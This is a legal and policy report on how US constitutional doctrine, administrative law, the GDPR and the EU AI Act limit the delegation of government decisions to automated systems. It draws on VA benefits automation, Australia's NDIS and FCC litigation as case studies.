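# Legal limits on delegating public and high-stakes decisions to automated systems

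## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine, and where can law step in?

In law, delegation means giving another person, body or system the power to make a decision that the law assigns to oneself. Legislatures delegate to regulators, and ministers delegate to officials who sign letters in their name. Governments, companies and armed forces now also delegate decisions to software, such as whether to approve a loan or which target a missile should strike. The main legal limits on delegation are the US nondelegation doctrine, which restricts how Congress may give its constitutional lawmaking power to others; Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that software alone makes about people; the human-oversight rules of the EU AI Act; and Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

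People delegate decisions to software for much the same reasons that legislatures delegate to experts, and they run into much the same problems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws the comparison with administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. An agency knows more than the legislature that supervises it and may want different things, but a legislature that interferes too much loses the benefit of the agency's expertise. An important legal difference is that software holds no office and nobody can sue it, so a person almost always keeps the formal power to decide, even if the software makes the decision in practice.

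### One claim, four arrangements

"Delegating" a decision can mean many things, as a claim for disability benefits shows. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to veterans whose military service injured them or made them ill. If a veteran files a claim for high blood pressure, an employee called a rater reviews the medical and service records, decides whether service caused the condition, and sets a percentage that determines the payment.

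Sometimes software only informs the rater. VA already works this way for more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. A tool called Automated Decision Support searches the veteran's file and compiles a summary sheet, and the rater decides. The attraction is speed, because collecting and reviewing evidence used to take up most of the time a claim was pending.

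Even a summary can affect the decision. VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, checked 60 of these sheets for blood pressure claims. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reported that 37% of the first 30 sheets and 57% of the next 30 were deficient, and that the errors led raters to wrong decisions in more than a quarter of the claims. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), each sheet included a warning that the system did not check every source and that raters still had to search the file themselves. VA has since changed the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress. But VA employees told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can lead to delayed or denied benefits.

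Software may also recommend an outcome. The veteran's file would then reach the rater with a proposed percentage, which the rater could approve or change. VA listed such a project, Smart Ratings Recommendation, in its December 2025 inventory of AI programs, but a spokesman later told The War Horse that VA had paused it indefinitely.

A bigger change comes when a system's decision takes effect unless a person objects. Suppose the system issued the blood pressure rating itself and payment began ten days later unless a rater stepped in. Unlike a recommendation, which somebody must act on, this rating would lead to payment if nobody acted, so a rater who was ill, busy or bored would in effect have approved the claim.

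Finally, software may decide alone. VA does this for a related benefit, the payments it makes to survivors when a veteran dies of a service-related condition. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes a system, in use since May 2020, that extracts data from scanned documents, applies fixed rules, writes the decision, authorises the money and sends the letter. No employee has to handle the claim. The system can only grant claims and sends the rest to staff, so no claim is refused without a person considering it.

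The software granted an estimated 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of those grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, often a failure to list the evidence or the findings in the survivor's favour. At least 2% led to improper payments. A check on outcomes alone would miss that the software, though usually right, mostly failed to give the explanation the law requires.

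A senior VA technology official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. That statement can be true without covering survivors' claims, which are a different benefit.

Engineers make finer distinctions. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale, at the top of which the computer acts without regard to the human. Another common set of terms describes the person as "in the loop" (confirming each action), "on the loop" (watching, with power to override) or "out of the loop". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds a milder grade, in which people make every decision with the system's output available to them. Its four grades are close to the four arrangements used here.

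VA's survivor system arguably doesn't "decide" anything. Staff wrote its rules, so perhaps they decided all 8,100 claims in advance and the computer only carried out their decisions. This seems roughly right for fixed rules, but it is much harder to defend when a system learned its behaviour from past cases, because no official ever chose the rule it applies.

### Authority on paper, control in practice

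The person the law assigns a decision to has formal authority over it, but practical control belongs to the person or system that actually determines the outcome. A rough test of whether an official has practical control is whether they could have reached a different result, and would have if the evidence had called for it.

Formal authority over a decision can separate from actual control of it even without AI. At VA's Philadelphia office, one senior employee gave the final authorisation on about 85,300 disability claims in three years, roughly 19 times the national average for the job. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) puts the average review at 4.7 minutes, against about 21 minutes for colleagues elsewhere. Of 32 decisions that investigators sampled, 27 had at least one error.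 The employee had full power to stop each of them. In practice, the people who prepared the files determined most of the outcomes, and software could just as easily have done their work.

Rules can also take control away from officials who try to exercise it. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with disabilities. Its officials have been able to modify a draft plan to suit each person. Under a new model, they could only accept or reject a budget generated by software, according to the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* (robodebt was an earlier Australian scheme of automated welfare debts). Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give a slightly different account in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, where staff who disagreed with a plan could only request a new assessment with different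 inputs. The agency's spokesperson had said that the tool was not an automated system because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that involving a human makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome, which seems the better view. The new planning model starts on 1 April 2027, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

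A statute can separate the official who legally makes a decision from the process that produces it. It can do this with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The NDIS amendments, which received Royal Assent on 20 August 2026 according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026), contain a clause under which what the program does counts for all purposes as the act of the agency's chief executive. The Australian Department of Health defends the clause in its *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) as a way to keep someone responsible and to preserve the claimant's existing rights of review. These are real benefits, but the clause also means that the chief executive is treated as having made decisions in cases they have never seen.

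Courts and watchdogs sometimes look past an official's sign-off to how the decision was actually made. Brennan and colleagues cite the New South Wales Ombudsman, whose view is that if automation prevents an official from exercising genuine discretion, even just in practice, the system conflicts with the statute that granted the discretion and its outputs are unlawful. Yet the Australian Department of Health says that a program generally needs no authority from Parliament if it only assists an official or recommends an outcome. It is unclear which position covers a recommendation that officials never change, since it formally only assists them but in practice decides the claim.

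The phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide all this. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to control engineering, where a loop is a circuit in which a sensor takes a reading, a person or machine responds, and the sensor measures the effect. A system that decides claims does not automatically provide this feedback, so the rater who approves a blood pressure rating may never learn whether it was wrong.

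### Where the law can intervene

A legislature or court that wants to limit any of this has five places to do it. In the veteran's case:

- Who may hold the power. A statute could say that only a VA employee may refuse a claim.
- What process the affected person is owed, such as notice, reasons, or a fresh look by a human being.
- How the system must be designed. The rules might demand testing, records, or a way for the rater to override the output.
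- Which uses are forbidden. The law could bar software from rating certain conditions at all.
- Who answers for harm, which decides whether a veteran who wrongly loses a year of payments can recover anything, and from whom.

The nondelegation doctrine concerns who may hold power. It allows Congress to delegate power if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids using solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, but where an exception applies, it gives that person procedural protections instead. The AI Act mainly imposes design duties and also bans a short list of practices. Directive 3000.09 sets design and testing requirements for weapons and requires specified senior officials to approve some of them.

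None of the four is mainly concerned with compensating people for harm, though the GDPR includes a right to damages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies human oversight as the safeguard that data protection law and the AI Act both rely on. If so, the protection these laws offer depends largely on whether the overseer controls the decision in practice or only signs off on it.

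The legal categories also do not match the four arrangements neatly. The AI Act sorts systems by risk, which *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) contrasts with sorting them by level of automation. A system that only makes recommendations can therefore still be subject to heavy legal duties. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

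### Who can change the rules, and who can enforce them

The limits also differ in legal kind, and this affects how long they last and who can use them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional doctrine | Nondelegation doctrine | The Supreme Court, by reading the Constitution differently, or the people and legislatures who can amend it | Courts, once someone with a concrete injury sues |
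| Statute | The Australian NDIS amendments | The legislature | Courts, and any agency that the statute empowers |
| EU regulation, which binds directly in every member state | GDPR, AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers), on a proposal from the Commission | National authorities and courts, and for some duties the Commission |
| Internal executive directive | Directive 3000.09 | The department's leadership, or a president who instructs it | The department's own chain of command; outsiders generally cannot sue on it |

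A rule may rank high in this order and still have little effect. The PACT Act, a 2022 US statute on veterans' benefits, required VA to send Congress a modernisation plan explaining how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA was already granting survivors' claims end to end, and the plan did not disclose this. The VA Office of Inspector General revealed it years later. An inspector general can investigate and publish findings but cannot order the department to stop, and this one recommended only that VA consult its own lawyers.

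### Automation bias and gradual handover

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. The blood pressure sheets look like an example, since the raters had the full file and a written warning and still made mistakes. But the raters may simply have been short of time, which would have left the veteran with the same result. The Philadelphia case shows that haste can make a review meaningless even when no machine is involved.

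In a gradual handover, decisions pass in practice from people to AI through a series of individually authorised steps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), on Australian public law, describes a general move from systems that assist public servants to systems that decide and act. VA, for example, began automating survivors' claims in 2020, introduced the evidence summaries in 2021, extended them from a few conditions to many, and announced more automation for survivors in May 2025. The pause on recommended ratings was a step in the other direction.

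Some of the steps are as small as an ordinary edit to a manual. VA's manual used to require a long written explanation in every decision on survivors' benefits, and the automated system did not produce one. In March 2025, after the inspector general pointed this out, VA dropped the requirement. It had a decent case for doing so, since staff often wrote short explanations anyway and the inspector general agreed that these could suffice. But the change meant that a standard the software had failed to meet no longer applied to human decisions either.

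Suppose that a machine's role in the blood pressure claim grows over ten years. At first it summarises the claim, then it recommends a decision, then its decision takes effect unless a rater stops it, and finally it makes the decision without any rater seeing it. Each step is properly authorised. The question for this report is whether the nondelegation doctrine, the GDPR, the AI Act, Directive 3000.09 and related statutes can restrain such a handover.

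## Does the US Constitution stop Congress from giving public power to software?

The Constitution mostly does not stop Congress from giving public power to software. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the Supreme Court's nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not pass that power on to anyone else. But the Court has used the doctrine to strike down grants of power to the executive in only one year, 1935. A statute that told an agency what to achieve and left it free to use AI would very likely survive. Its validity would be doubtful if a private company's model in effect made the choice, or if Congress named the software itself as the decision-maker.

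### The intelligible principle test

Congress has always left some decisions to others. Early statutes let the Postmaster General choose among post roads and let the President impose embargoes when he thought public safety required them. In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished strictly legislative powers, which Congress must keep, from details that it may leave to others, though he conceded that nobody had drawn the exact line between them.

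The test courts now use dates from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set import duties and let the President raise or lower them by up to 50% to offset differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries. An importer argued that only Congress could set a duty. The Court upheld the statute because Congress had set out an "intelligible principle" that the President had to follow. Judges applying the test today look for a general policy, limits on the agency's authority, and standards clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them.

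In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute. One part let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without specifying when he should (*Panama Refining*). The other let him approve industry-wide "codes of fair competition", which trade groups could draft (*Schechter Poultry*). In that case, the Court ruled unanimously for a Brooklyn poultry business that had been convicted of violating the poultry code.

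Since then the Court has accepted loose instructions, such as to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" gas rates. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court confirmed that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader powers. An agency action that will affect the whole economy therefore requires more guidance than one that settles a narrow technical point.

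*Gundy v. United States* (2019) briefly made the nondelegation doctrine look like a threat to federal statutes again. Congress had let the Attorney General decide how a sex-offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. Four Justices upheld the law by reading it to require the Attorney General to register those people as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach to delegation if a majority wanted to. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, and called for a much stricter test.

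Congress has told VA to compensate disabilities that result from service, which is ample guidance under this test for deciding the veteran's claim for high blood pressure. That does not change whether a rater reads the file, a rater approves a program's suggestion, or the program issues the rating alone. A court applying the test examines what Congress wrote for the agency, so it has no reason to look at how the agency processes claims.

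### A charge on the phone bill

The fullest recent treatment of the nondelegation doctrine is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for this through a quarterly charge on their revenue. If the FCC expects to need 25% of all carrier revenue in a quarter, a carrier expecting $100 million must pay $25 million, and it may pass the cost on to its customers.

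Congress set no rate or cap, but the statute requires the money to be "sufficient" for the programme. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, does most of the calculations instead of the FCC. It estimates the programme's expenses and adds up the revenue figures that carriers send in. An association of carriers owns the company.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit organisation, joined a carrier and several consumers in challenging the 25.2% charge for the first quarter of 2022. They won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court held that Congress's delegation of power to the FCC and the FCC's delegation to the company were unconstitutional in combination. It did not decide whether either delegation was unconstitutional on its own.

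The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC must raise enough to fund the programme but no more than it needs. Those needs are limited because Congress described the programme in some detail, requiring the subsidised services to be essential, affordable and already in wide use. The challengers wanted a special rule for taxes that would require Congress to set a numerical limit. Kagan answered that such a rule would allow a meaningless cap of $5 trillion but not a tight limit expressed in words.

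Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He considered the charge a tax and found no case in which the Court had let an agency tax people domestically without Congress setting the rate, apart from some old property taxes with a fixed total. The FCC alone had raised the rate from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37%. That increase is a poor measure of how much the FCC has expanded its own power because, as Gorsuch acknowledged, the revenue the rate applies to has shrunk. Kagan compared total receipts with those of 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that they had risen from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion after adjusting for inflation.

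The majority also rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that two lawful delegations can combine into an unlawful one. The public nondelegation doctrine stops agencies from legislating, and the private one stops private bodies from governing, so a law that comes close to violating both still violates neither. The Court distinguished *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), where two layers of job protection each weakened the same presidential power to remove an officer. Combining a broad statute with heavy use of software therefore raises no extra constitutional problem. A series of steps that each loosen the same official's control over the same decision looks more like *Free Enterprise Fund*, because each step compounds the last. That argument would be new, and the Court did not encourage it.

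### Private delegates

The second half of *Consumers' Research*, on the private nondelegation doctrine, matters more for AI. This doctrine limits the power that government may give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers and their miners set wages and hours by agreement and bind everyone else in the industry to them. The Court objected that private businesses may have interests opposed to those of the competitors they would regulate.

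Congress tried again, and this time the coal boards could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission would approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the resulting rule is that private actors may help the government only if they work under a federal agency that has authority over their activities and supervises them. Letting a few businesses regulate their rivals can also violate due process, which is a separate protection.

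The FCC's contractor passed easily because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can review any of its actions afresh. The contractor may not make policy and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the private doctrine exists as a separate rule, since she could find nothing in the Constitution's text that supports a flat ban. One concurrence does not threaten the doctrine, but it is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

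### "Regardless of how freely given"

Consumers' Research conceded that the FCC approved the contractor's projections, but argued as a fallback that it did so too automatically for the approval to be more than a rubber stamp. The same objection could be made when a busy official approves a computer's output. The Court replied that it did not matter how often the FCC revised the projections, because the contractor's recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

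Suppose VA bought a model that recommends ratings, and raters accepted every recommendation for a year. If the ruling is read literally, a private nondelegation challenge would probably fail, because no rating took effect without an employee's approval. The Court accepted formal authority as sufficient and declined to measure practical control.

The Court said that a low rate of revision is ambiguous. The FCC might be ignoring the contractor's figures, or the task might be so tightly defined that there is little to dispute. Disagreements could also have been resolved in private, since former commissioners had told the Court that the contractor shares its projections informally beforehand. The same ambiguity affects AI, because reviewers who accept everything may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading. But software usually records how long a file was open and what the reviewer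 looked at. If the logs showed a thousand approvals at four seconds each, most of the ambiguity would be gone. The rule would still protect the arrangement, because it is broader than the reason the Court gave for it.

The facts also limit how broadly the sentence applies. The contractor did arithmetic on revenue, estimated expenses under detailed FCC rules, and had to refer unsettled questions back to the agency. A model that rates disability claims will encounter unsettled questions in many files, such as how much weight to give a doctor's vague note, and it will resolve them without flagging them unless its designers make it do so. A challenger could fairly argue that such a model does more than advise.

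The timing of the agency's review also matters. Under the FCC's rules, the published charge is "deemed approved" if the agency does nothing for 14 days, and the challengers argued that this let the contractor's numbers become law without the agency acting. The Court disagreed only because the FCC had already reviewed the numbers and set the charge before the 14 days began. The waiting period just gave the FCC time to reconsider. So the decision does not cover a system whose ratings take effect after ten days unless a rater objects, if nobody has looked at them first.

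Appeals courts are now arguing over almost exactly this point in cases about horse racing. A 2020 statute lets a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, propose and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent challenges to the statute back to three appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits (D'Angelo, *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, 2026).

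The Sixth Circuit upheld the corporation's enforcement powers in December 2025. It reasoned that a judge within the FTC, and possibly the FTC itself, can review sanctions, and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the corporation to ask permission before it pursues anyone. The Fifth Circuit (2026) disagreed on 11 June 2026, and found nothing in *Consumers' Research* to change its earlier view. It reasoned that the corporation can investigate, fine and sue without first asking the FTC, and that its penalties apply immediately unless someone pauses them, so review at the end comes too late to put the FTC in charge.

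The disagreement is partly procedural, because the Sixth Circuit was considering a challenge to the whole statute, and such a challenge fails if the statute has any valid application. Oklahoma's petition against that ruling reached the Supreme Court in May 2026, according to the Court's docket for *No. 25-1325* (2026). The federal government has asked the Court to overturn the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions from both circuits were still pending on 8 September 2026.

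The result will matter for any privately run system whose decisions take effect before they are reviewed. If an agency let a vendor's system impose fines, subject to appeal, the arrangement would probably be unconstitutional under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. Under the Sixth Circuit's, it might be constitutional if the agency had the power to tighten its rules, even if it had never done so.

### Tool, vendor or delegate?

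All of this assumes that a court would treat AI like a private contractor, but it might not. The most influential alternative is Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017), which treats machine learning largely as a tool. They compare an algorithm to a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, which an agency can use without delegating power to it. Even if an algorithm were a delegate, they argue, it would have a very intelligible principle, because its designers must state mathematically what it is to maximise or minimise. They also think the worry in *Carter Coal* largely disappears, since an algorithm has no business interests to protect.

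The thermometer comparison fits the fixed rules behind VA's survivor payments better than it fits a system that learned from data. A thermometer measures a temperature that exists independently of the measurement, but the right disability rating is not an independent quantity that a model can detect, because someone has to judge how the law applies to the evidence.

The mathematical argument has a different problem, which is that the Constitution requires the guidance to come from Congress. In *Whitman* the Court said that an agency cannot fix an overly broad statute by adopting limits of its own, so a formula chosen by the agency's programmers cannot fix one either. The argument also doesn't fit today's general-purpose language models, because the company that trained the model chose the mathematical goal before anyone at the agency wrote instructions for it in ordinary English.

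Still, courts would probably treat a system that an agency builds and runs itself as the agency's tool. The private nondelegation doctrine would then not apply, and the public nondelegation doctrine would require no more of the statute than it does now. Any remaining objection would be that the agency may not pass on its own task (subdelegation) or that only a properly appointed officer may exercise the power.

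A model rented from a company is harder to describe as the official's own instrument. The vendor decides what goes into its training, how it handles doubtful cases and when to replace it with a new version, so its output is in part the vendor's judgment. That points to the private doctrine. A court would look for the kind of subordination that the FCC had over its contractor, such as whether the agency could inspect the model, refuse an update, or switch it off and continue its work. A vendor may also have a stake in the outcome, contrary to Coglianese and Lehr's assumption that algorithms have none. If an AI company's model helped to write safety rules for AI companies, it would raise the *Carter Coal* problem directly.

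Courts have experience with bodies that are hard to classify as public or private. To decide whether Amtrak, the passenger railway corporation, was part of the government, the Supreme Court considered who had created it, who controlled its board and who defined its mission. A model has no board, but someone could ask similar questions about it. Who sets its goals and who can change them would matter more than who owns the servers.

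The remaining possibility is that AI is a new kind of delegate. Suppose Congress passed a statute saying that the universal-service charge "shall be the figure that the model produces", with no official involved in setting it. If the model were a fixed formula, Congress would have made the rule itself, much as it does when it ties a benefit to inflation. But if the model could keep learning after the statute passed, Congress would have approved rules that did not yet exist.

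The nondelegation doctrine would have most force against software that answered to no official. The Court tolerates broad grants of discretion because it regards an agency that carries out a statute as using executive power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, stressed that the President controls that power and answers to voters for it. He would be stricter with independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot dismiss at will, because voters cannot tell whom to blame for a bad decision. Presidential control would be weaker still over such software, and blame harder to assign. The wording of *Hampton* also weighs against such a delegation, since it refers to a "person or body" that Congress directs to follow its principle, and a program is arguably neither.

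But a legislature can easily avoid the problem by assigning the power to an official and letting the official use the model. It can also copy the deeming provision in Australia's disability scheme and declare the model's output to be the official's own decision. Formally, the delegate would then be a human officeholder. The Constitution may therefore prevent Congress from giving power directly to software while still allowing the methods that legislatures would actually use.

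### Major questions

Courts can also limit delegation by reading statutes narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, they presume that Congress has not given an agency power over matters of vast political and economic significance unless the statute clearly says so. In the best-known example, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to read the Clean Air Act as authorizing a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Unlike the nondelegation doctrine, the major questions doctrine lets Congress grant such power if it does so clearly.

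In 2026 the Court decided a very large case of this type, and its decision somewhat weakened the doctrine. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency, to impose tariffs that raised more than $200 billion. On 20 February the Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act authorises no tariffs. The vote was again six to three, and Roberts wrote the opinion (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026; Arnold & Porter, *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, 2026).

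The six Justices agreed on the text but split over the major questions doctrine. Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in full, according to *The Constitutional Price of Tariff Diplomacy*, an analysis by the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result without the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. That seems fair judging by the vote count, although all six still refused to read such a large power into two ordinary words.

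The major questions doctrine probably wouldn't stop an agency from handing its work to AI. If VA claimed that its general power to make regulations allowed it to have software decide every veteran's disability claim, that would certainly be a significant change. But in the leading cases the government was claiming a new power over the public, whereas VA already has the power to decide these claims and would only be changing how it exercises that power. A judge who thought the change important enough might extend the doctrine, but this would be a stretch. The doctrine is probably even less likely to limit military uses of AI, since the Court had never applied it to national security, as Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in 2025.

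### Would a stricter doctrine help?

Gorsuch argues for reviving the nondelegation doctrine on grounds of accountability. He says agencies now make most of the rules Americans live under, often through officials the public has never heard of, and legislators like this because they avoid the blame. Reading statutes narrowly cannot solve this, since Congress can hand over its power in clear words. He would have Congress settle the policy and let others fill in details, find facts on which the law depends, or do non-legislative work.

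Gorsuch's critics dispute the history. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that the founding generation knew of no general ban on delegating legislative power, as long as Congress could supervise its use and take it back. Their evidence includes the early statutes on post roads, patents and embargoes. Gorsuch replies that these involved foreign affairs or other matters that were not really legislative, and that a federal property tax of 1798, which critics also cite, was capped at $2 million. His reply accounts for many of the examples, but it depends on a distinction between "legislative" and "executive" powers that does not appear in the statutes.

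Another argument for allowing delegation rests on Congress's supremacy. If an agency can act only within a statute, and Congress can amend or repeal that statute whenever it likes, then delegating is one way Congress exercises its power. Judges who strike the statute down take that choice away from the elected branch. The argument's weakness is that Congress must pass a new law to take the power back, and a president who enjoys the power can veto it.

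The Justices who favor a stricter limit on delegation have lost ground for now. In 2019 three Justices, including Roberts, dissented in *Gundy*, and Alito was open to joining them. Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, wrote later that year that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration. In 2025 Roberts and Kavanaugh both joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, but their votes are only limited evidence of a shift because the challengers did not ask the Court to replace the existing test. A Georgia company fighting limits on refrigerants has since asked it to do so, in a case covered by Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. The Court declined to hear that case, which is not a ruling on the merits.

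Reviving the nondelegation doctrine would limit AI less than its supporters might hope. Justice Gorsuch's test would restrict how much policy Congress can leave to an agency, whether the agency uses people or software. Congress could still make a law's effect depend on facts that the executive finds, and agencies most want to use AI to find facts in large sets of records. For example, whether a veteran's high blood pressure began in service is a question of fact. Even under the strictest version of the doctrine now proposed, Congress could leave that question to VA, and the doctrine would not require a person to answer it.

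## What must officials of a US agency still decide themselves?

An agency's officials must make the final decision themselves, consider the evidence and give reasons that a court can review, though software may do most of the work beforehand. These duties come from the statute that grants the agency its power, from the Constitution's rules on appointments and due process, and from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules and decide cases. Courts examine an agency's stated reasons quite closely but rarely ask how much thought an official gave to a decision before signing it.

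### Passing the power to someone else

The leading case on subdelegation concerns telephone switches. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established local phone companies had to share with new competitors, considering whether the competitors would be "impaired" without access. The FCC found that competitors generally needed the switches serving homes and small businesses, but it let state regulators decide otherwise for their local markets.

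In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, struck this arrangement down. It held that an official may delegate a power to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but may not delegate it to an outsider, even a state government, unless Congress has authorised it. The court reasoned that an agency remains accountable for its own staff, whereas outsiders blur responsibility and may pursue their own goals. The FCC had offered to hear complaints about the states' decisions, but it had not promised to respond by any particular time, or at all.

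An agency may ask outsiders for facts or advice, and it may make its own approval depend on somebody else's. For example, the superintendent of a national seashore required drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. But the agency has to make the final decision itself, and it may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice.

According to Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, the FCC might have won if the states had sent it only recommendations. Even if it had accepted nearly all of them, each time it would have made an explicit decision that the losing side could challenge. Stephenson, who clerked for the judge who wrote the opinion, also notes that the court gave no weight to the states' better knowledge of local markets. By the same logic, an agency could not excuse unlawfully handing decisions to a vendor by showing that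 the vendor's model was more accurate than its own staff.

Here too, software that VA builds and runs resembles a subordinate, while a vendor's model looks more like an outsider. Under the veterans' benefits statute, the Secretary "shall decide" the questions of law and fact on which benefits depend, so VA would probably break the law if it let a vendor's model issue blood pressure ratings with no employee deciding them. Other statutes leave more room to delegate. Stephenson contrasts the FCC's statute with one that referred to "standards prescribed by the Secretary", under which the Supreme Court let states settle part of the definition of unemployment.

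If a rater approves each rating, the model's output is only advice, unless the approval is a rubber stamp. Stephenson says the D.C. Circuit's opinion leaves it unclear how to tell the difference. *Consumers' Research* makes the question harder, because the Supreme Court said in that case that it did not matter how readily the FCC approved its contractor's figures. The ban on rubber-stamping probably survives, because the Supreme Court was ruling on the Constitution and the D.C. Circuit was interpreting a statute, but any agency accused of rubber-stamping will now quote the Supreme Court.

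### Officers and the power to overrule them

The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls who may exercise significant federal authority. The President appoints principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. Ordinary employees don't have to be appointed in either of these ways.

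*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) began when an administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, $300,000 and barred him from the industry. The commission's staff had picked the judge. The Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer of the United States, because he had a continuing position and significant powers over evidence and outcomes, so the commission itself should have appointed him. Lucia got a new hearing before someone else.

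Before *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a panel of administrative patent judges, who were appointed as inferior officers, could cancel a patent, and no principal officer could reverse the decision. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers may not make such decisions final for the executive branch. It let the director of the Patent Office review the panel's decisions, and added that the director need not review every one.

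If an agency replaced an administrative law judge with a model and no officer adopted the results, nobody with a valid appointment would be exercising the judge's power, and the decisions would very likely be invalid. The Appointments Clause probably protects our veteran much less, because VA hires raters as ordinary employees and others in the department can review their work.

*Arthrex* is also easy to satisfy formally. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court upheld the appointment of a panel of experts whose recommendations determine which preventive care insurers must cover, partly because the health secretary could block a recommendation before it took effect. If an automated system issued a million decisions a year, a department head's power to reverse any of them would seem to be enough, even though no department head could look at more than a tiny fraction. The Court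 has not had to decide whether a power of review still counts when there are too many decisions for anyone to review.

### Must the official read the file?

The Supreme Court addressed this question in four cases between 1936 and 1941, all about what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates, and the agents claimed that he had done so without hearing or reading the evidence. In the first *Morgan* case the Court said that this would be unlawful, because "the one who decides must hear". An examiner could still take the evidence in his place, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered it himself.

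The agents later questioned the Secretary, Henry Wallace, in court. He had read parts of the record, which ran to more than 10,000 pages, for its general sense, and had read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home. The Court did not object to that, though it threw out the rates because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. In the last of the four decisions, it said the trial court should not have let them question Wallace at all. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the Court thought senior officials deserved the same protection.

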